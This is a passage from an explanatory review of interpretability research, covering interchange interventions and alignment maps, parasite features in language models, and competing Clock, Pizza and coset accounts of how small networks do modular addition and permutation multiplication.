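4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
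5. The network solves the task.

Under this map, every interchange intervention gives the result that the algorithm predicts, including swaps of several variables from several sources.

The proof works through the network one layer at a time, much as in the XOR example. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many activity patterns, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each pattern its own value in every coordinate. Swaps don't change the spare coordinate, so it still encodes all the information about the base. After a swap, the layer therefore contains enough information about the base and the sources to determine the algorithm's output.

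The map then has to send each mixture to an activity pattern that leads to that output. Assumption 3 guarantees that at least one such pattern exists. Since a tiny change in activity does not change the output when there is a clear winner, there are uncountably many such patterns, so an unused one is always available. Similarly, reaction-time models with unrestricted distributions can fit any data.

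### Whether real networks meet the assumptions

Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption, but lists of arbitrary real numbers, such as the inputs in the hierarchical equality experiments, do not. Computers also store each activation with limited precision, so one coordinate cannot label infinitely many inputs, and the proof does not strictly apply to a network running on actual hardware. This makes little difference in practice, because a 32-bit activation has about four billion possible values and Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on about a million swaps.

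The second assumption matters more. The earlier XOR network, whose hidden neurons compute "a OR b" and "a AND b", violates it, so no map, however flexible, can recover B's variables from those neurons. We can therefore rule out some algorithms when a network discards information.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely discards no information about its input. Their proof covers the activity of a whole layer at all text positions, and they only conjecture the same for a single position. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through perceptrons trained on hierarchical equality and found no two with identical activity, though some came very close. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activity produced by two inputs was about 0.0003 when the inputs agreed on both equalities and 0.015 when they differed on at least one.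 These networks therefore nearly discard everything except the two equalities.

The third assumption can fail in a language model that has many more words than dimensions, because some words may then never get the top score. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found that this is rare. The fourth is easy to meet with a large network and a short algorithm.

The fifth looks unavoidable only when an input is swapped with itself, which leaves the network's own answer in place. Such swaps are rare in a random sample. Any swap between different inputs gives the map a new mixture that it can redirect, so a network can get a high IIA on a task that it cannot do.

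### Three kinds of map on small networks

To see whether gradient descent can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues trained three-layer perceptrons with 16 neurons per layer on hierarchical equality and fitted three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the search can only choose which neurons carry each variable. The linear map is the orthogonal matrix of ordinary distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, a small neural network in which every step has an exact inverse. They scored each map on 10,000 swaps held out from its training.

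The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the two-equality and left-only algorithms scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, which would normally suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 1 in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the variables are. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80% for the two-equality algorithm.

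The algorithm whose only variable is the identity of x1 stayed near 50% with all three maps. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the non-linear map scored over 99% on those same swaps. With the full training set of 1.28 million, it never rose above 55%. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to express the complicated function in their proof. To recover x1, it would have to separate activity patterns that the network has made nearly identical. A test that uses a flexible map of practical size can therefore still rule out an algorithm, at least one that needs information the network has nearly discarded.

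The most telling experiment used networks with a known algorithm. The task was to compare three pairs of objects and output true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. Two algorithms solve it:

And-Or-And: (x1 = x2 AND x3 = x4) OR (x3 = x4 AND x5 = x6)

And-Or: x3 = x4 AND (x1 = x2 OR x5 = x6)

The first algorithm stores the values of its two brackets. The second algorithm stores whether x3 equals x4, and the value of its bracket. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another network to encode the second algorithm's variables in the same layer. They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

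| Algorithm trained into the network | Its own IIA, linear map | Rival's IIA, linear map | Rival's IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 1 | about 0.75 | nearly 1 |
| And-Or | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, but the non-linear map did not distinguish the two. The first network was trained to use And-Or-And. When both of that algorithm's variables are false, x3 may or may not equal x4, so they are not enough to determine the value that the rival algorithm, And-Or, stores. The non-linear map must have recovered that value from other information in the layer, which And-Or-And does not need.

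### Language models that cannot do the task

For language models, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. Their algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver is the first or second of the two people introduced, then outputs the other person's name. They swapped half the coordinates in a middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

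| Model | Does it solve the task? | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all four sizes | No | close to 100% |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | lower than before training |
| Trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | Yes | close to 100% |

The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have been doing part of the task too.

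A failed search did not always rule out a map either. In a repeat with five differently initialised models of the largest size, one model learned the task but the search found no good alignment for it, probably because the search had not converged. In an untrained 31-million-parameter model, the search made no progress between steps 4,000 and 6,000, and then the error suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have rejected an algorithm that a longer search could fit.

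### Maps that have to work on new inputs

The theorem proves only that a map exists. It does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this, and call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. Their main tests used new sentences, but the names in them could have appeared in training. When they tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and the linear map did fairly well. Requiring a map to work on new names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

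However, this requirement may not separate two algorithms in the same trained network. In the And-Or experiments, the test inputs were new random vectors, so the maps had not been fitted to the objects in them, but the wrong algorithm still passed. Training the network may organise its activity so well that a map for the wrong algorithm generalises as easily as a map for the right one.

Sutter and colleagues compare the problem with an older debate about probes, which are small models that read a variable from a network's activity. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable instead of reading it, and researchers never agreed on how much power to allow. Alignment maps raise the same difficulty because linear maps miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while non-linear maps may let every algorithm pass. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, and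 using linear maps where there is reason to believe the variables are stored linearly.

One could also make assumptions about the structure of the computation. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, consider systems in which many low-level variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors. They show that the factors are identifiable, up to simple relabelling, if each has "anchor" variables linked to it alone. This condition may be hard for a neural network to meet, because a single neuron often helps represent several things.

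### Directions that matter only under intervention

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the construction in the theorem, but a rotation can still produce a misleading success. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" involving two directions in a layer. Activity along the first differs between inputs but doesn't affect later layers. Activity along the second is the same for all the inputs but would affect later layers if it changed.

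Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and its activity is (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. A researcher can swap either coordinate, or rotate the axes by 45 degrees and swap the activity along the diagonal. The source activity minus the base activity is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1).

| What the researcher swaps | Activity after the swap | Effect on the output |
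|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | none, because later layers ignore it |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | none, because nothing changed |
| Activity along the diagonal | (0, 1) | the output changes |

The diagonal seems to carry a variable that controls the output, although neither coordinate does so in normal runs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute that followed in *Parasite Features*. Makelov and colleagues considered such explanations unfaithful because they exploit activity that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions might come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that they depend on the definition of causality used.

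Wu and colleagues' main point is that an explanation can use a direction that later layers ignore and still be correct. Suppose an earlier layer writes a variable along the diagonal, so that the activity is always (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers read only the second coordinate. Swapping along the diagonal is then exactly right, even though later layers ignore half of what the swap changes.

A researcher can tell the two examples apart by swapping the second coordinate alone. This also changes the output when the variable is genuine, but it has no effect in the illusion because that coordinate never varies. The result will be harder to interpret in a trained network, where the second direction may vary slightly from one input to the next.

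### Patched activity that no input produces

The illusion works by creating the activity (0, 1), which neither the base input nor any similar input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such activity divergent. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that the paper distinguishes harmless divergence, which stays in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which activates representations outside the network's normal range.

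It therefore makes sense to compare patched activity with normal activity before trusting a successful swap. This check can expose an illusion like the one above, but an unrestricted map can still pass it. In the XOR example, the map for A sent one swap to (0.01, 0), which is almost the same as the activity for the input (0, 0). This works whenever some real input leads the network clearly to the desired answer, because all activity close enough to that input's activity gives the same answer.

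### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues use a thought experiment about grammar to introduce a case that is harder to detect, because the direction that changes the output is one the network normally uses. An English verb agrees with its subject in number but not in gender. "The key next to the counter" continues with "is", and "The keys next to the counter" with "are".

We can add one neuron to a language model that handles this correctly, with a value of −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same. A map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the number of the verb. Swapping the combined variable from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can make the model continue with "are". This result suggests that the model uses gender to choose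 the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on the model's outputs.

The example combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature, with a steering direction, which controls the output when the change along it is large enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature if the two directions are unrelated in the model's normal computation. Trained models often already contain suitable directions, so nobody has to add a neuron.

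The weak point of this definition is the word "unrelated", which Sutter, Yao and colleagues define only informally. They suggest two conditions that should usually be sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the point on the steering direction at which the output changes.

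### When a linear map can combine two directions

Any swap of one coordinate under a linear map has the form

patched activity = base + (source − base, measured along a reading direction) × writing direction.

A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, but a general invertible linear map can read along one direction and write along another. It can therefore turn each unit of difference along the discriminative direction into k units of movement along the steering direction.

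Whether a suitable k exists depends on five quantities:

- D: along the discriminative direction, the two classes of input lie more than D from zero, on opposite sides.
- S: the output takes one value when the steering coordinate is above S, and the other when it is below −S.
- m: the largest distance from zero that normal activity reaches along the steering direction.
- g: the smallest gap between normal activity and either steering threshold.
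- r: the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

A swap between classes has to push any base past the threshold, which k × 2D ≥ m + S guarantees. A swap within a class must not push it across, which k × r < g guarantees. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists if the two directions are not parallel and

(m + S) / 2D < g / r.

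Suppose D is 0.9, S is 1, m and g are 0.5, and r is 0.2. The left side is then 0.83 and the right side is 2.5, so any k between them works. The condition requires well-separated, tightly clustered classes, but no connection between the two features inside the network.

The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's, because swapping an input with itself leaves the network's answer unchanged. The assumption holds for a model that adds correctly but not in the grammar example, where a good model continues "The woman" with a singular verb. A successful map in that example shows that gender can control the verb under intervention, which falls short of full causal abstraction.

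A second theorem covers rotations, for which k is not a free parameter. It requires D to be larger than m + S and each class to be compact along both directions. With the numbers above, D is 0.9 and m + S is 1.5, so the theorem does not guarantee that a rotation would work.

### Parasites in trained models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for the gender-to-verb parasite in Pythia 1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the layer's activations, applies a general linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps one of those two. They fitted it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. It could control the verb in many layers, and more strongly than a rotation could.

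In GPT-2 medium, a plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map. In the best layer, either kind of map made the target verb form roughly 12 times as likely relative to the other form. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether the rotation had also found a parasite. It probably had, since the supposed rule is nonsense.

They also fitted a map to sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is", which they gave to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The adjectives should determine the next word. The map instead steered between "positive" and "negative" using whether the subject was food or entertainment. On new sentences, swapping the topic made the target word, on average, 37 times as likely relative to the other word.

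This parasite passed a test in which none of the nouns or adjectives had appeared in training, whereas the map for the untrained Pythia model failed on new names. Sutter, Yao and colleagues place their work alongside 2025 papers by Geiger, Christopher Potts and others that ask researchers to check whether results are robust and generalise. Parasites of this kind would pass at least one of the obvious checks.

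### Carrying the one

Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so that explanation is unlikely to mislead anyone. Two-digit addition is a more realistic case. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, is that a model might add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and store a "carry" variable that records whether to increase the tens by one.

Llama 3.1 8B correctly completes over 99% of prompts like "The sum of 27 and 64 is". This sum, 91, involves a carry, but the one in "The sum of 18 and 11 is" does not. If a researcher copies the value of the carry variable from the second prompt into the first, the answer should fall by 10, to 81. Earlier work tried to align this variable using a rotation and failed. A slightly more flexible map succeeded, most clearly in layer 20, on 1,000 problems not used in training.

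To check whether the flexible map had discovered a carry variable that rotations had missed, Sutter, Yao and colleagues kept the same inputs and changed the target. They looked for a map that would use the carry to change the answer by 1, then by 2, and so on up to 9. Each of these maps worked on at least 96.6% of tests. Carrying never changes a sum by 7, for example, so at least nine of the ten explanations are wrong. The success of the tenth is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses the carry variable as proposed.

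### How to recognise a parasite

The map swaps only one of the two coordinates it processes, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues could draw the whole plane. They moved a randomly chosen prompt to each of many points in the plane and recorded how the answer changed.

In the carry plane, the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters on one diagonal, in a region where the answer does not change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie on either side, along the other diagonal. Suppose the clusters are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Swapping the first coordinate moves a prompt to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the answer changes. Swapping both coordinates would move the prompt into the other cluster and leave the answer unchanged. If the plane encoded the variable, swapping both coordinates should work at least as well as swapping one.

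For comparison, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the same picture for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. Singular and plural prompts each lie in the region that produces the matching verb form. The same type of map can therefore find a faithful feature, in which case the picture looks different.

Perpendicular discriminative and steering directions can be a sign of a parasite, but a parasite can also occur without them. The angle is a less reliable guide than the position of the prompts, because the linear part of the map can stretch the plane, which can change its angles but cannot move a prompt from one output region to another. With only one faithful example, it is uncertain how well the diagnostic would work on less clear cases.

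In a separate experiment, removing the two-dimensional carry subspace from layer 20 lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. When the digits are random, 45% of additions involve a carry, so a model that relied on the carry subspace alone should have made far more mistakes.

The small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses the subspace. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that language models can compensate for missing components, as GPT-2 does when its backup attention heads take over. The drop is also somewhat larger than the variation among the random subspaces, so the subspace may contribute a little. The researchers could not run the same experiment for gender and verbs, because performance can't drop in a model that doesn't follow the rule.

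Together, the geometry, the removal experiment and the maps for 1 to 9 are good evidence that the map found a parasite. Llama might still have a carry variable, stored in a non-linear form that this map cannot detect.

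## Rival algorithms proposed for the same trained networks

Researchers built most of the rival explanations described so far to test a method. In three cases, however, they have proposed competing algorithms as serious explanations. The disputes concern addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, the multiplication of permutations, and ordinary addition in language models.

### The Clock

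In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers with a modulus of 59. Each network first represented a number as an embedding, a learned list of activations. In many of the networks, the 59 embeddings formed circles.

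Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described an algorithm that uses such circles. Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock. Let p be the modulus and let w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle.

1. Place a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point for a + b:

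 cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

 sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

3. Score every candidate answer c by how near it lies to that point:

 score(c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

At a single frequency, the right answer scores 1, but some wrong answers come close. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 1, an answer that is 1 too high scores 0.994. Networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, an answer that is 7 too high scores 0.99, because 7 × 17 is 119, which is two full turns of 59 steps plus one step. Under the Clock formula, the same answer scores −0.62 at frequency 3 and 0.19 at frequency 44, so its total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

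### The Pizza

The second step of the Clock multiplies a's coordinates by b's. A transformer can use attention to do this, but in one of the two main networks, Model A, Zhong and colleagues had fixed the attention at a constant value. Model A still learned the task, and they proposed a different algorithm for it, the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two embeddings:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

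The average points along half the angle of a + b, and its length depends on a − b. The first factor can also be negative, in which case the average points the opposite way. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. The network can take the absolute value of each coordinate of the average and subtract the second from the first, which gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b). Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last step is the same as the Clock's, so

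score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

This score differs from the Clock's only in its first factor. Three pairs of inputs that each sum to 4 on a 12-hour dial, with a frequency of 1, illustrate the factor's effect.

| Inputs | Clock's score for 4 | Pizza's score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 and 11 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the dial, which has no direction. A Pizza network needs other frequencies to handle such pairs, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

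### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to design two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, uses the gradient of a candidate's score, which is the list of how the score would change if each number in an embedding rose slightly. They computed one gradient for a's embedding and one for b's, took the cosine similarity of the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), and averaged it over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

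A Pizza network uses only the average of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the measure is 1. For the Clock, the gradient of the score is (cos w(c − b), sin w(c − b)) with respect to a's embedding and (cos w(c − a), sin w(c − a)) with respect to b's. Their cosine similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs of inputs.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the scores of correct answers. The researcher groups the input pairs by a − b, finds the standard deviation of the scores within each group, averages these, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a Pizza network, correct answers with the same a − b have about the same score, so the result is near 0. If a − b makes no difference, the result is near 1. (A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same score, which would leave zero divided by zero, so the measure relies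 on real networks being slightly imperfect.)

| | Model A, constant attention | Model B, ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A fits the Pizza algorithm well. Model B is clearly different, although its gradient symmetricity is noticeably above zero, the value a pure Clock would have.

Zhong and colleagues also removed everything from the embeddings except one circle. In Model A, the Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Because the formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% is not even partial support for the Clock. Accuracy was more informative, because with one circle left, Model A was right on only 33%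 of inputs and failed completely at certain values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91% and Model B 100%.

They then trained networks with degrees of attention ranging from Model A's to Model B's. As attention increased, both measures shifted from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and the shift occurred at higher attention in wider networks. Some networks had intermediate values, perhaps because they ran the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others.

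The dispute covers only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. They counted embeddings as circular in 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned modular addition, and in between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody in the dispute has worked out an algorithm for those. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Part of this discrepancy may be due to Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, which required the main components of the embeddings to be almost perfect waves.

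### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Of the possible answers from 0 to 90, only 10 is in both sets. Mathematicians call such sets cosets.

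A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a set of answers that resembles one, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. At frequency 17, answers that are 7 apart are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron that responds most strongly to the right answer c also responds strongly to c − 7 and c + 7, and a little less to c − 14 and c + 14. Neighbours are 20 apart at frequency 3 and 4 apart at frequency 44. Only c is near the centre of the approximate cosets at all three frequencies.

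McCracken and colleagues tested this on perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers. They fitted waves to each neuron's activity and, over a wide range of training settings, could replace the neurons with those waves without lowering accuracy. In the first layer, a single frequency per neuron was usually enough. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the number in their trained networks grew the same way.

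The Clock and the Pizza do seem to share this outline. Both finish by adding up cos w(a + b − c) over several frequencies, and they differ only in how much weight each frequency gets on a particular input. This was already clear from the two formulas, so the fact that the networks fit the outline doesn't favour either algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of points that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, Zhong and colleagues were right about the implementations, and the new account describes both in less detail, which moves the dispute to another level of description without settling the original one.

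### Whether any trained network runs the Clock

A second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that networks with ordinary attention don't run the Clock at all. Everyone who wrote the first paper also worked on this one, so it is not an independent check.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, grouping the neurons by frequency. These inputs would trace a circle if the network ran the Clock, with one point for each value of a + b, and would fill a disc if it ran the Pizza, because averages of points on a circle lie inside it. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both gave a disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation in each. The neurons in the supposed Clock network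 also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which is the dependence on a − b that was meant to identify the Pizza.

They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs each neuron responded to most. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The discrepancy was 0.02–0.03 between networks with constant and ordinary attention, and 0.17–0.21 between either of these and a perceptron that receives the two embeddings side by side.

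Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong and colleagues' two measures, distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity, and recomputed the second using every combination of a, b and c. They found that neither measure always separates the two designs, though the discrepancy between the designs was larger for gradient symmetricity (0.78) than for distance irrelevance (0.21). In their table they label the larger discrepancy a "very strong difference", but in the nearby text they describe the two designs as very close under all metrics. They also report that in networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons respond to a + b directly, as if attention were doing a little multiplication.

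The most likely interpretation is that these networks mostly run the Pizza algorithm, with a small amount of Clock-like multiplication. That would explain both the disc and Model B's gradient symmetricity of 0.33. If so, Zhong and colleagues found a real difference between the designs but described a difference in degree as a difference in kind.

Later work helps explain how ordinary neurons carry out the Pizza. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied perceptrons with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency. Its outgoing weights formed a wave whose phase, or starting angle, was twice that of its incoming weights, and the phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the errors cancel when many are added together. Chun Hei Yip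 and colleagues had shown in 2024 that adding up neurons of this kind gives a score proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c), the same score the Pizza produces. However, He and colleagues' network adds the two embeddings before any other step, which makes its gradients symmetric by design, so it can't show what a network with attention does.

An interchange intervention could test the Clock more directly. The base input could be (10, 10) and the source input (23, 56), since both pairs add up to 20 modulo 59. In a network that uses frequency 17, the researcher would copy the source's activity for that frequency, just after attention, into the base run. If the network runs the Clock, this activity depends only on the sum, so nothing should change. If it runs the Pizza, the frequency's contribution to the right answer should drop to about 3% of its former size, because 23 and 56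 are almost opposite on that circle. The network would probably still answer 20, since its other frequencies support that answer, so the researcher would have to record the scores. A contribution between 3% and 100% of its former size would measure how far the network mixes the two algorithms.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them. Multiplying two permutations means applying one and then the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied perceptrons with one hidden layer, trained to output the product of two permutations.

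One proposed algorithm uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. The simplest example uses 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange five objects. To multiply permutations a and b, the network would look up their matrices and multiply them. For each candidate answer c, it would then multiply that product by the inverse of c's matrix. The score of c is the trace of the resulting matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. With these 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of objects left in their original place. It is 5 if c is the correct answer, because the inverse of c then returns every object to its original place, and at most 3 otherwise. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations, since a rotation by an angle t has a trace of 2 cos t.

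In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same network architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, apart from the trivial case of multiplying 1 and −1 to track whether a permutation is odd or even. In their account, each neuron checks whether the product belongs to a particular set of permutations, such as all that send object 1 to place 5.

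To see how a neuron can do this, suppose the first permutation sends object 1 to place m, and the second sends whatever is in place n to place 5. Their product sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when m equals n. The network can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron receives the value of n from one input and minus the value of m from the other, so the total is zero exactly when the places match. The neuron passes on positive totals but turns negative ones into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the negative ones. If either neuron is active, the product is not in the set of permutations that send object 1 to place 5. There are 25 sets of this kind, one for each combination of object and place, which are also cosets and together identify any permutation.

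If the neurons check cosets, each input should contribute one of a small number of values to a neuron, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this if the neurons help to multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For over 99% of the neurons, the values varied less within a coset than across all inputs, and in most cases they barely varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

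They also changed the networks in ways suggested by the coset account.

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Use absolute values instead of turning negative totals into zero | 100% |

The representation account also predicts the two sign results, so they do not decide between the accounts. Flipping the sign of one of two matrices flips the sign of their product, which gives the right answer the lowest score, and flipping both leaves the product unchanged. The last test, which uses absolute values, is the best one. It makes a single neuron respond to positive and negative totals alike, so a network that checks cosets should perform even better. The average loss, an error measure that accounts for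 the network's confidence, did fall from about 2 in a million to less than one in a trillion, an improvement the representation account gives no reason to expect.

Stander and colleagues could also explain most of the original evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the networks' scores follow the trace, and Stander and colleagues proved that a count of the cosets c shares with the true product would follow it too.

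### An account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a pattern that both sides had missed. The networks often use a representation with 4 × 4 matrices, each of which permutes the same five evenly spaced vectors. An input's contribution to a neuron is how far one of these vectors extends in a fixed direction after it is multiplied by the matrix of the input permutation or of its inverse.

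The result is always one of the same five vectors, so the contribution takes at most five values, which is the coset pattern. The contribution is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues prove that a contribution has this form exactly when it shows both patterns. Each side had therefore described the neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer. McCracken and colleagues later wrote that the coset result refuted the representation account as a universal explanation. That is fair of the claim that the networks multiply matrices, but not of the claim that the neurons are linked to representations.

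The new account also explains why, in the original data, the networks learned one of the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A full circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, so the common representation needs 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

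In the full circuit, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the true product. So if an ideal version of the network gets one pair of inputs right, it gets every pair right.

### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues used this symmetry to compare the accounts in a way that needs no interventions. Anyone can establish a network's accuracy by running it on all 14,400 pairs of permutations. If an explanation is good, it should allow a shortcut. A compact proof is a guarantee that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, obtained with less computation than trying every input. Jason Gross, one of the paper's authors, had developed the approach with other colleagues on a simpler task. It has four steps:

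1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate a minimum for the lead that the right answer has over its nearest rival in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a maximum for how much of that lead the real network could lose, given how far its weights are from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the minimum lead is larger than the maximum loss. The real network must get all of these right.

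If the right answer leads by at least 10 points in the idealised network, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 6, the right answer also leads in the real network. If they could reduce it by 12, the real network may well be right, but the explanation doesn't prove it. The guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation can only weaken it.

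Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Basis for the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues' account, all networks | 50.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' account, the 55% of networks with no visible departure from it | 91.7% |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and zero for the rest. It was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and this advantage grows with the number of permutations.

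When the proof failed, Wu and colleagues could often see why. In some networks, the direction that was supposed to be fixed varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the vector pairs were missing. All the networks showed both the coset pattern and the representation pattern, so the earlier evidence could not have revealed that some of them worked differently.

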